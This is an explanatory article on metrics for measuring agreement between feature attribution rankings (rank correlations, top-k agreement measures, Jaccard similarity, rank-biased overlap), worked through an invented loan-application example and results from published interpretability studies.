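# Metrics for measuring agreement between feature attribution rankings

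## What is compared when two explanations are compared

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, showing how much, and in which direction, each feature contributed to one prediction. For example, if a bank's model assesses a loan application, the attribution might give the applicant's income a large positive score, existing debt a negative score, and most other features scores close to zero. An explanation method is a procedure that produces such a list. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two methods often return different lists for the same prediction of the same model. Agreement metrics quantify the difference, but they do not all measure the same aspect of it. Some come from statistics, some come from research on search engines, and researchers designed others specifically to compare attributions.

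*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution of a prediction $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$. The baseline represents the absence of the features being credited. In a loan model, for example, the contribution of an applicant's income could be measured relative to the average applicant, while an image classifier could use a black image as its baseline. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the baseline.

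### How the scores come about

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. The fitted coefficients are the features' scores. The user can limit how many features get a coefficient, and the rest get a score of exactly zero.

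KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is also a weighted linear regression on perturbed inputs, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the change in the prediction when that feature joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the features could join. The weights are quite unlike LIME's. With eight features, a perturbed input that keeps only one feature, or drops only one, gets 20 times the weight of an input that keeps four.

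Several other methods use the model's derivatives. The plain gradient scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which is the rate at which the prediction changes when the feature changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value. *SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, because the derivative can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person.

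Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients corrects a flaw in the plain gradient. Suppose a model has a single feature $x$, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although only $x$ could have produced the output. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, attributes the full output of 1 to $x$. DeepLIFT also works where the gradient is 0, because it compares the network's activations with those on a reference input and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the features.

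Attention weights differ from the other scores because a language model with an attention mechanism computes them over the words of its input as part of its ordinary processing. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) rank words by attention weight as they would by an attribution, though they call the practice "less rigorously motivated".

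Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input.

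Two methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives the entire output to $x_1$, while a Shapley calculation gives each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *GRANITE* (2026), a paper on finding regions of the data where explanations agree, traces such differences to how a method simulates the absence of a feature and how it treats effects that several features produce jointly. Its definition of disagreement holds everything else fixed. An explanation of one prediction and an explanation of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset describe different things, so a low agreement score between them would mean little.

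### One loan decision, two explanations

In an invented example, a loan application has eight features, and a positive score means that a feature counts towards approval. Two methods, run on the same model, produce explanations A and B.

| Feature | Meaning | A | B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | income | +0.40 | +0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| f2 | existing debt | −0.30 | −0.18 | 2 | 3 |
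| f3 | years in current job | +0.20 | +0.28 | 3 | 2 |
| f4 | age of oldest credit account | −0.10 | +0.09 | 4 | 4 |
| f5 | savings | +0.04 | +0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| f6 | length of the loan | −0.03 | −0.02 | 6 | 7 |
| f7 | years at current address | +0.02 | +0.03 | 7 | 6 |
| f8 | number of dependants | +0.01 | −0.04 | 8 | 5 |

The ranks come from the absolute values of the scores, largest first:

- A: f1, f2, f3, f4, f5, f6, f7, f8
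- B: f1, f3, f2, f4, f8, f7, f6, f5

Ranking by absolute value is a sensible convention. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people typically pick the top features by magnitude and ignore the sign. Sorting by signed score would put existing debt last in both explanations, below features that hardly matter.

Income comes first in both explanations, and the top three features are the same (income, debt and years in the job), but debt and years in the job swap places. The age of the oldest account, f4, has a negative score in A and a positive one in B. Features f5 to f8, whose scores are close to zero, are in exactly the opposite order in B.

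It is not obvious how much the reversed tail should count. Its four features account for less than a tenth of the total absolute score in either explanation, and very small changes can reshuffle them. Savings falls three places because its score shrinks by 0.03, while debt shrinks by 0.12 and falls only one place.

Even the opposite signs on f4, which look like the most serious conflict, can arise without a mistake. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to its output for every year of account age. The applicant's oldest account is 9 years old, and the average applicant's is 19. Gradient times input gives 0.01 × 9 = +0.09, the score in B. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is 0.01 × (9 − 19) = −0.10, the score in A. Both scores are correct for this model, because nine years of credit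 history help the applicant compared with having none and hurt compared with the average applicant's 19.

The scores in column A add up to 0.24 and those in column B to 0.55, so the two explanations cannot both satisfy completeness relative to the same baseline.

### What a measure keeps and what it drops

An attribution contains four kinds of information: which features matter, their order, their signs and their sizes. The sizes determine the order, and the order and a cut-off together determine which features are at the top. But the order does not determine the sizes, and the set of top features does not determine the full order. Eight features without ties have 40,320 possible orders but only 56 possible top-three sets, so each set is compatible with 720 orders. A ranking by absolute value omits the signs.

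People who work with explanations need different parts of them. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues often checks whether salary outranks credit score in loan approvals, which depends only on the order of the features. Another had seen a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called that "a clear disagreement", regardless of the ranks. Almost none of the interviewees compared the sizes of attributions directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

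Signs are more useful for some data than for others. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor would want to know which is which. With photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures when they dropped the sign of the gradient. They suggest that this is because the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Attention weights are never negative, so they have no sign to compare.

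Each agreement measure uses only some of this information. In the table below, the top-k features are the k features with the largest absolute scores, and both rank correlations compare rankings by absolute score.

| Measure | Which features are on top | Order | Sign | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement: share of the top-k features in common | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank agreement: share in the same position | yes | yes | no | no |
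| Sign agreement: share in common with the same sign | yes | no | yes | no |
| Signed rank agreement: share with the same position and sign | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau: correlation of the full rankings | no cut-off | yes | no | no |
| Pearson's r: correlation of the raw scores | no cut-off | through the sizes | in part | up to scale and shift |

Doubling every score in one explanation leaves Pearson's r unchanged, which is convenient when two methods use different units. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves r unchanged, even when this changes some scores from negative to positive, so r reflects signs only indirectly.

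Ranks can hide differences in the raw scores. Feature f4 is fourth in both rankings, so a measure that uses only ranks treats it as a perfect match, even though its raw scores differ by 0.19, the widest gap of any feature in the example.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which compares the feature attributions of different classifiers, uses coarser measures than these. On some datasets, it checks only whether two classifiers have the same top feature. A and B agree completely by that standard, since both have income first. On two other datasets, it groups strongly correlated features and counts agreement between groups. Two explanations that pick different members of a pair of near-duplicate features then count as agreeing, whereas a feature-by-feature comparison would count them as disagreeing.

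A published figure is usually the mean of the chosen measure over many predictions. Neely and colleagues, for instance, draw 500 inputs from each of their test sets. Any information that the measure leaves out for a single prediction is also missing from the mean.

For the loan application, the score ranges from 0.125 to 1, depending on the measure and how many top features it covers, even though the sixteen numbers in A and B stay the same. When a study reports that two methods disagree, the size of that disagreement may therefore depend on the measure as well as the explanations.

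## The case for correlating the whole ranking

Comparing only the top features requires choosing how many to include, such as three or ten. A rank correlation avoids this choice by comparing the complete rankings. It gives a score between −1 and 1. Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score 0 on average, regardless of the number of features.

An advantage of rank correlation is that unrelated rankings score close to 0. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared the attention weights of an image model with gradient-based importance scores on 10,000 test images. For most images, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was only about 0.05, while the cosine similarity of the same scores (the cosine of the angle between the two lists as vectors) was above 0.7. That cosine is weak evidence of agreement, because two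 long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a cosine of about 0.75. Lists without negative entries all point in roughly the same direction. For scores that are never negative, a cosine of 0.7 may therefore mean no relation at all, so a tau near 0 is much easier to interpret.

Ranks also have no units, so "third most important" means the same thing whichever method produced the score. A full ranking is still usable when a list of top features means little. Krishna and colleagues considered top-k features meaningless for single pixels, so for gradient methods on photographs they calculated only a rank correlation over all the pixels.

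### Rho, tau and the share of matching pairs

Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation, Pearson's r, with ranks in place of scores. If $R_i$ and $S_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two explanations, the general formula, which *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) uses in a study of language models' internal representations, is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

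Without ties this simplifies to a formula that needs only the difference $d_i = R_i - S_i$ for each of the $n$ features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the loan application, the differences are as follows.

| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 existing debt | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| f3 years in current job | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
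| f4 age of oldest account | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| f5 savings | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| f6 length of the loan | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| f7 years at current address | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| f8 number of dependants | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences sum to 22, so rho is 1 − (6 × 22)/(8 × 63) = 0.74. Because rho squares the differences, one feature that moves three places lowers rho as much as nine features that each move one place. Savings and the number of dependants account for 18 of the 22.

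Kendall's tau works on pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both explanations put the same feature of the two ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Eight features make 28 pairs. A and B put debt and years in the job in opposite orders, and do the same for all six pairs within the tail. That makes 7 discordant pairs and 21 concordant ones, so tau is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.50.

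Krishna and colleagues add pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. They designed it for data scientists who want to know, for example, whether salary outranks credit score. For A and B it is 21/28 = 0.75. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so it contains the same information as tau on a different scale. Two unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0 but an average pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, so a value of 0.55 may look like moderate agreement even though it corresponds to a tau of 0.10. In tests on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for pairwise rank agreement than for most of their other measures, probably in part because unrelated rankings already average 0.5.

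Rho and tau are not interchangeable either. The same two explanations have a rho of 0.74 and a tau of 0.50. For weak correlations in long lists, tau is usually about two-thirds of rho, so a tau of 0.2 in one paper and a rho of 0.3 in another may indicate the same amount of agreement.

The pairs also show where A and B agree. Six pairs are within the four leading features, six are within the tail, and the other 16 compare a leading feature with a tail feature. The two explanations agree on all 16 because both rank income, debt, years in the job and account age above the other four features, which is most of the information in the full ranking. A user who cares only about certain features can compare just those, since Krishna and colleagues define both of their correlation measures for any set of features the user selects. Rho is 0.80 for f1 to f4 alone and −1 for f5 to f8 alone.

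### Ranking by signed or absolute value

All these figures rank the features by absolute value. Ranking by signed score, from the most positive to the most negative, gives different orders:

- A: f1, f3, f5, f7, f8, f6, f4, f2
- B: f1, f3, f4, f7, f5, f6, f8, f2

The squared differences now sum to 24 and there are six discordant pairs, so rho falls slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71, while tau rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Both coefficients change little, but different features now account for the disagreement. The age of the oldest account ranks fourth in both explanations by absolute value, but seventh in A and third in B by signed value. It is now the worst mismatch, contributing 16 of the 24 in squared differences and four of the six discordant pairs. Squaring gives that one long move a large effect on rho. For tau, the four discordant pairs involving account age are offset by the tail, where only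 two of the six pairs are still discordant. Tau rises because both explanations now put years in the job ahead of debt, a pair they order differently by absolute value.

In other cases, the choice between ranking by signed or absolute value decides the result. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a paper on explaining text classifiers, uses tau to test whether a method gives a different word ranking for a different predicted class. A good method should, so a low tau is better, and the paper marks averages below 0.05 as sound. Raw attention weights score close to 1 because they produce nearly the same ranking whichever class they are meant to explain. In a model with two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the plain gradients for the two classes are exact opposites. The gradient therefore fails the test if words are ranked by absolute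 value, which gives a tau of 1, but passes if they are ranked by signed value, which gives a tau of −1.

A study that reports a rank correlation should state whether it ranked features by signed value or by magnitude. Comparisons with attention weights generally have to use magnitude, because those weights have no sign.

### Attention weights compared with other scores

The best-known use of tau is such a comparison in *Attention is not Explanation*, where Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the words a model gives high attention also matter by other standards. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They calculated tau over all the words of each text, comparing the attention weights first with the absolute size of each word's gradient and then with the change in the model's output when they left the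 word out.

The table gives the results for the gradient on five of their datasets. The averaging model, included for contrast, processes each word separately instead of reading the text in sequence. For datasets with two classes, the figures are for texts in the class coded 0.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Mean tau, BiLSTM | Share of texts with a significant tau, BiLSTM | Mean tau, averaging model |
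|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Anaemia (hospital discharge notes) | 2,188 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Across Jain and Wallace's datasets, the mean tau between attention and gradients in the BiLSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. They called these correlations modest and concluded that attention weights do not agree strongly or consistently with standard importance scores.

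The differences in the column of significant results are largely due to text length, as the paper notes. A tau of 0.40 on SST is significant for only 59% of the sentences, while a tau half that size on CNN is significant for nearly all the articles. By the usual approximation, a 19-word sentence needs a tau of about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, and a 761-word article needs less than 0.05. Significance here shows only that the rankings are related, and in a long text even a very weak relation can be significant.

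Jain and Wallace also recognized that a text contains many irrelevant words, whose order may be close to random, and that this noise could lower tau even if the important words match. They had two replies. First, the noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much, yet those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Second, the averaging model's input contained irrelevant words too, but the correlation between its attention weights and the leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's.

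These replies are good evidence against the claim that noise explains everything, but weaker evidence about the important words. The gradient and the leave-one-out score both measure how a word affects the output, so they could agree even on the order of words with tiny effects. Attention weights have no comparable reason to put unimportant words in that order. Attention could therefore match the other two on the top-ranked words and still correlate worse overall. Jain and Wallace wrote that agreement might be strong for the top-k features only, but that "the trouble would be defining this k", and then correlating two sets that do not contain the same features. Neither difficulty arises with tau, which is a fair argument for using the full ranking.

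### Related and unrelated methods

Neely, Schouten and colleagues extended the comparison to newer methods and a newer kind of model in *Order in the Court* (2021), and published a fuller account of the same experiments in 2022. Two of their five datasets contain single texts, the film-review sentences of SST-2 and the longer reviews of IMDb. The other three, MNLI, SNLI and Quora Question Pairs, contain pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide, for instance, whether one implies the other. They tested a BiLSTM and the newer DistilBERT, a compressed version of the transformer model BERT. They trained each model three times from different random seeds and applied every explanation method to 500 test inputs for each trained model.

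Some of the methods are closely related. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values using a procedure derived from Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP does so using one derived from DeepLIFT. The methods in each pair should agree, so the pairs can be used to check the measure. The table gives the lowest and highest mean tau over the five datasets.

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
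| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP (related) | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP (related) | 0.58 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

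On DistilBERT, every related pair of methods has a higher tau than any unrelated pair. Tau over all the words therefore does detect real similarity between methods, even with irrelevant words included. Surprisingly, the Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP rankings are almost uncorrelated on DistilBERT, although both methods are meant to approximate the same Shapley values.

Neely and colleagues excluded pairs of related methods from their averages because including them would have inflated agreement. Among the remaining methods other than attention, the mean tau was 0.4281 for the BiLSTM and 0.1088 for DistilBERT. This means that two methods ordered, on average, about 71% of word pairs the same way on the BiLSTM and about 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% expected by chance. Attention's mean tau with the other methods was similarly low on both models, at 0.1814 for the BiLSTM and 0.1658 for DistilBERT.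 Agreement was higher on single texts than on sentence pairs, most clearly on the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with Spearman's rho and Pearson's r.

### Similar heatmaps with a tau of 0.01

The same authors found an example that counts against the measure. For one SST-2 sentence, they drew a heatmap for each method on DistilBERT, colouring each word by its score. The heatmaps look much alike, and almost every method except Integrated Gradients highlights "technically", but the average tau across the methods is 0.01.

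Tau can be that low because it counts every pair of words equally. A typical sentence has a few words that decide the prediction and many that hardly affect it, so most pairs consist of two unimportant words. The effect grows with text length. Suppose two methods rank the same ten words of a 179-word review as most important, in the same order, and rank the other 169 at random. Tau would then average 0.11, about what LIME and Integrated Gradients scored on IMDb with DistilBERT. That score is consistent with the two methods picking the same important words, but also with weak agreement spread over the whole review.

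For the SST-2 sentence, the heatmaps probably overstate the agreement between methods somewhat. If every method had ranked "technically" first in a sentence of average length and ordered the other words at random, tau would still average about 0.11. A value of 0.01 suggests that some methods ranked the word high but not first, or that they disagreed about the other words more than they would by chance. Similar colours are a looser standard of agreement than similar rankings, though they may be closer to what a person takes from an explanation.

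The loan example shows the same weakness. If B had its four tail features in the same order as A, rho would rise from 0.74 to 0.98 and tau from 0.50 to 0.93, even though those features all have scores close to zero. Reversing the four most important features would lower rho and tau by exactly as much as reversing the four least important ones.

Results on photographs fit this explanation but don't prove it. Krishna and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.8977 between LIME and KernelSHAP when the features were large regions of an image. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad when the features were single pixels. They suggest that feature size could explain the gap. An image has far more pixels than regions, and many pixels have almost no importance. But the two comparisons also involve different methods, so feature size may not be the only cause.

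### Vital signs that move together

Rank agreement is worse if small changes of order are a concern, because it counts only features that hold exactly the same position in both rankings. In the loan application, debt and years in the job have swapped places, which reduces rank agreement for the top three features to 1/3 but lowers rho by only 0.02.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, measured agreement between explanations of models that used hospital data from Australia. One of their models predicted from vital signs whether a ward patient would deteriorate in the next eight hours, and another predicted readmission within 30 days. The team took most of their agreement measures from Krishna and colleagues but left out rank agreement on the advice of their clinical collaborator, who considered exact positions uninformative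 for interdependent data such as vital signs. Pulse and blood pressure change together, as do breathing rate and oxygen flow, so their order in an explanation can vary without any difference in the patient's condition. The team instead used Spearman's rho over the whole feature set, together with the overlap of the top features.

In their results, exact matches quickly became rare as the comparison included more features. On the vital-signs data, all the methods named the same top feature in 84% of cases. They named the same top two, in either order, in 20% of cases, and the same top three in fewer than 3%.

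Rho handles interdependent features well only when they are ranked close together. If one method gives all the credit to pulse and another gives it all to blood pressure, each feature is near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other, and rho falls sharply even though a clinician might read both explanations the same way. Brankovic and colleagues therefore had good reason to prefer rho to rank agreement, but it only partly solves the problem of interdependent features.

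### Measurements on newer models

The BiLSTM was already an old design in 2021, and DistilBERT, from 2019, is very small compared with current language models. Explanations of a current model might therefore agree more or less than explanations of these two did. Newer studies still correlate full rankings, though many rank something other than the words of a text or compare something other than two explanation methods.

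*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of models that detect dementia from speech transcripts, comes closest to the earlier experiments. It compares Integrated Gradients with Partition SHAP, a variant of SHAP that assigns credit through nested groups of words, and reports a Spearman's rho of 0.362. That corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.25, within the range that Neely and colleagues found for unrelated methods on the BiLSTM. Both methods highlighted the same broad kinds of evidence, such as the vocabulary people use to describe a picture, but they often differed on individual words. Only 11 of the top 20 words from Integrated Gradients had the same sign in Partition SHAP.

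*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranks 116 features extracted from film-review sentences by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into simpler components. When the features were ranked by absolute score, the correlations among SHAP and two gradient-based methods were between 0.42 and 0.80, with the two gradient-based methods closest to each other. The weights of a small classifier trained on the features had correlations of 0.04 or less with all three. This resembles the older results for attention, where related methods agree best and weights read directly out of a model correlate weakly with other methods' scores.

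Other papers hold the explanation method fixed and vary something else. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the words of ten sentences by attention in ten variants of one model, and found a mean rho of 0.637 between variants. *XU-RS* (2026) required repeated calculations to reach a median rho of at least 0.90 before it accepted its attributions for a Llama model. It compared rankings of six sections of a multiple-choice prompt (the question, the four options and the answer prefix), not of single words. With six items, one swap of neighbours gives a rho of 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89, so the threshold allows only one swap in a typical comparison. Adding up the scores within each section also removes most of the noise from unimportant words, but loses the detail about which words mattered.

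Two recent papers differ on whether ranks or raw scores work better. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) tests whether the words that drive a model's answer also drive the explanation it writes for that answer, with LLaMA3.2-3B among its models. Spearman's rho ranged from about 0.05 to 0.32 and separated good explanations from bad ones better than cosine similarity, whose values were close together. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares the attributions of different open language models with one another. In that comparison, the squared Pearson correlation was steadier than rho because many of the scores were close to zero.

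*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses the same coefficients to compare how methods rank a language model's training documents by relevance to one output. For each test input, it calculates rho, tau and a third measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, then averages the results. Two methods can produce different overall rankings and still contain much of the same information, so the paper adds its own test. It fits a simple statistical model to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents the other method ranks higher. The model's accuracy on pairs not used for fitting shows how much of one ranking can be recovered from the other, even where rho and tau are low.

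## The case for comparing only the top features

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features in an attribution "the most critical piece of information" in their daily work. They typically looked at the first five to ten features. A rank correlation over a long list can therefore fall because of differences among features that users rarely look at.

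The 25 interviewees were data scientists at three American companies in technology and financial services. All had at least a year's experience and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their jobs. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The table shows which parts of an explanation they compared.

| Part of the explanation | Interviewees who relied on it |
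|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Signs of the top features | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Order of the top features | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Relative order of particular features of interest | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the last row could involve features far down the list.

The interviews are good evidence of what these people read, but weaker evidence of what they should read. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so they probably knew the methods better than most users do. Their habit of reading five to ten features may also come partly from the software, since LIME lets users limit how many features it scores. Even so, a mistake at rank 40 does not mislead users who read only the top ten features.

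Another reason to compare only the top features is that a wrong feature there is easy to recognise. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added columns of random numbers to three tabular datasets and trained neural networks on them. A network has no reason to use a random column unless it has overfitted, so a good explanation should keep those columns out of its top five features. On the Electricity dataset, LIME put at least one random column in the top five about 11.8% of the time, while a random ordering would have done so more than 98% of the time. On the Bank Marketing dataset, SmoothGrad did so 43.1% of the time. This test examines one explanation at a time and does not measure agreement, but it gives a clear meaning to being in the top five, whereas it hardly matters whether a random column ranks twelfth or fifteenth.

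### Four ways to count a match

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' answers into four measures. Let $T_k(A)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in explanation A, and let $M = T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)$ be the features that both top-k sets contain. Let $r_A(f)$ be the rank of feature $f$ in A and $s_A(f)$ its sign. Then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|M|}{k}$$

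$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in M : r_A(f) = r_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in M : s_A(f) = s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in M : r_A(f) = r_B(f),\ s_A(f) = s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

All four range from 0 to 1. For the loan application, the following features count as matches.

| Measure | Matches at k = 3 | Score | Matches at k = 4 | Score |
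|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | f1, f2, f3 | 1 | f1, f2, f3, f4 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | f1 | 0.33 | f1, f4 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | f1, f2, f3 | 1 | f1, f2, f3 | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | f1 | 0.33 | f1 | 0.25 |

At k = 3, A and B have the same features with the same signs, but only income is in the same position, because debt and years in the job are swapped. Moving to k = 4 adds the age of the oldest account, which is fourth in both but has opposite signs, so rank agreement rises and sign agreement falls. Signed rank agreement falls to 0.25 because income is the only one of the four features that matches in both position and sign.

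Signed rank agreement cannot exceed rank agreement or sign agreement, and neither of those can exceed feature agreement, because each stricter measure adds a condition to the same count. When a study finds that methods agree better on features than on positions, part of that result is therefore true by definition, and the useful information is the size of the gap.

Sign agreement also depends on how many top features the two explanations share. If they share only two of their top five, sign agreement cannot exceed 0.40, even if both signs match. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement removes this effect and gives the fraction of shared features with the same sign. For A and B, that fraction is 3/3 at k = 3 and 3/4 at k = 4.

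### One extra feature at the top

Rank agreement is much harsher than the other measures. Suppose a third explanation, C, has the same scores as A except that the number of dependants gets +0.50 instead of +0.01. That feature moves from last place to first, and every other feature moves down one:

- A: f1, f2, f3, f4, f5, f6, f7, f8
- C: f8, f1, f2, f3, f4, f5, f6, f7

At k = 3, A and C share income and debt, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Their rank agreement is 0, the same as for two explanations with no top features in common. Yet seven of the eight features have identical scores in A and C, and so appear in the same order. Rank agreement compares absolute positions, so inserting a single feature at the top shifts every later feature out of its matching position.

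A data scientist who said in an interview that the order of the top features mattered probably did not have this rule in mind. Krishna and colleagues write that their interviewees favoured the exact definition, but they also tried a softer one, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for a near miss:

$$\text{weighted rank agreement} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f \in M}\left(1 - \frac{|r_A(f) - r_B(f)|}{k}\right)$$

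For A and B at k = 3, income gets a credit of 1 and the two features that swapped places get 2/3 each, so weighted rank agreement is 0.78, compared with 0.33 for rank agreement. For A and C, it is 0.44, compared with 0. Weighted rank agreement is always at least as high as rank agreement because exact matches still get full credit and the other shared features get partial credit. The higher values that Krishna and colleagues found with it on the COMPAS data therefore follow from the definition.

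They also calculated Spearman's rho for only the features in at least one of the two top-k sets. This avoids one of the difficulties Jain and Wallace raised, that two top-k sets may contain different features. Both explanations score every feature, so each feature in the combined set has a rank in both. For A and B at k = 3, the combined set is f1, f2 and f3, and rho is 0.50.

However, the combined set has its own bias. For A and C, it contains f1, f2, f3 and f8, and rho is −0.20, even though the two explanations share two of their top three features in the same order. Rho is negative because f3 and f8 each belong to only one of the top-k sets, so each ranks high in one explanation and lower in the other. Every such feature lowers rho. If the two top-k sets have no features in common, the correlation over the combined set must be negative, even if the rest of the two rankings match closely.

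### Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity also measures the overlap of two sets, but divides by the size of their union:

$$J = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{|T_k(A) \cup T_k(B)|}$$

If the two sets share $m$ features, the union has $2k - m$ members. With $F = m/k$ for feature agreement, this gives

$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m} = \frac{F}{2 - F}$$

At k = 3, A and C share two of the four distinct features in their top-k lists, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 and a feature agreement of 0.67. When half of the top features match, feature agreement is 0.50 and Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Both measures rank pairs of explanations for a single prediction in the same order, but their values differ, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in one study and a feature agreement of 0.50 in another may describe the same overlap.

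Feature agreement and Jaccard similarity can be converted into each other for a single prediction, but their means over several predictions cannot. Suppose that two methods share five of their top ten features on every prediction, while two other methods share all ten on half of the predictions and none on the rest. Mean feature agreement is 0.50 in both cases, but mean Jaccard similarity is 0.33 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

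Jaccard similarity is the natural choice when the sets have different sizes. If a user limits LIME to three features and another tool displays five, feature agreement has no single k to divide by, but Jaccard similarity can still divide by the size of the union. When both sets have k members, feature agreement is easier to interpret because it is the share of the top features that match.

### Rank-biased overlap

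With any fixed k, the feature in position k counts fully and the next one does not count at all. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) replaces this cutoff with weights that shrink gradually down the list. It comes from research on search engines, where comparing results poses a similar problem because two engines may return different pages and few users look far beyond the first ones. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed RBO in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* because they found no existing measure that met all their criteria. They wanted one that gives more weight to high ranks and also works for lists that are incomplete or share only some items.

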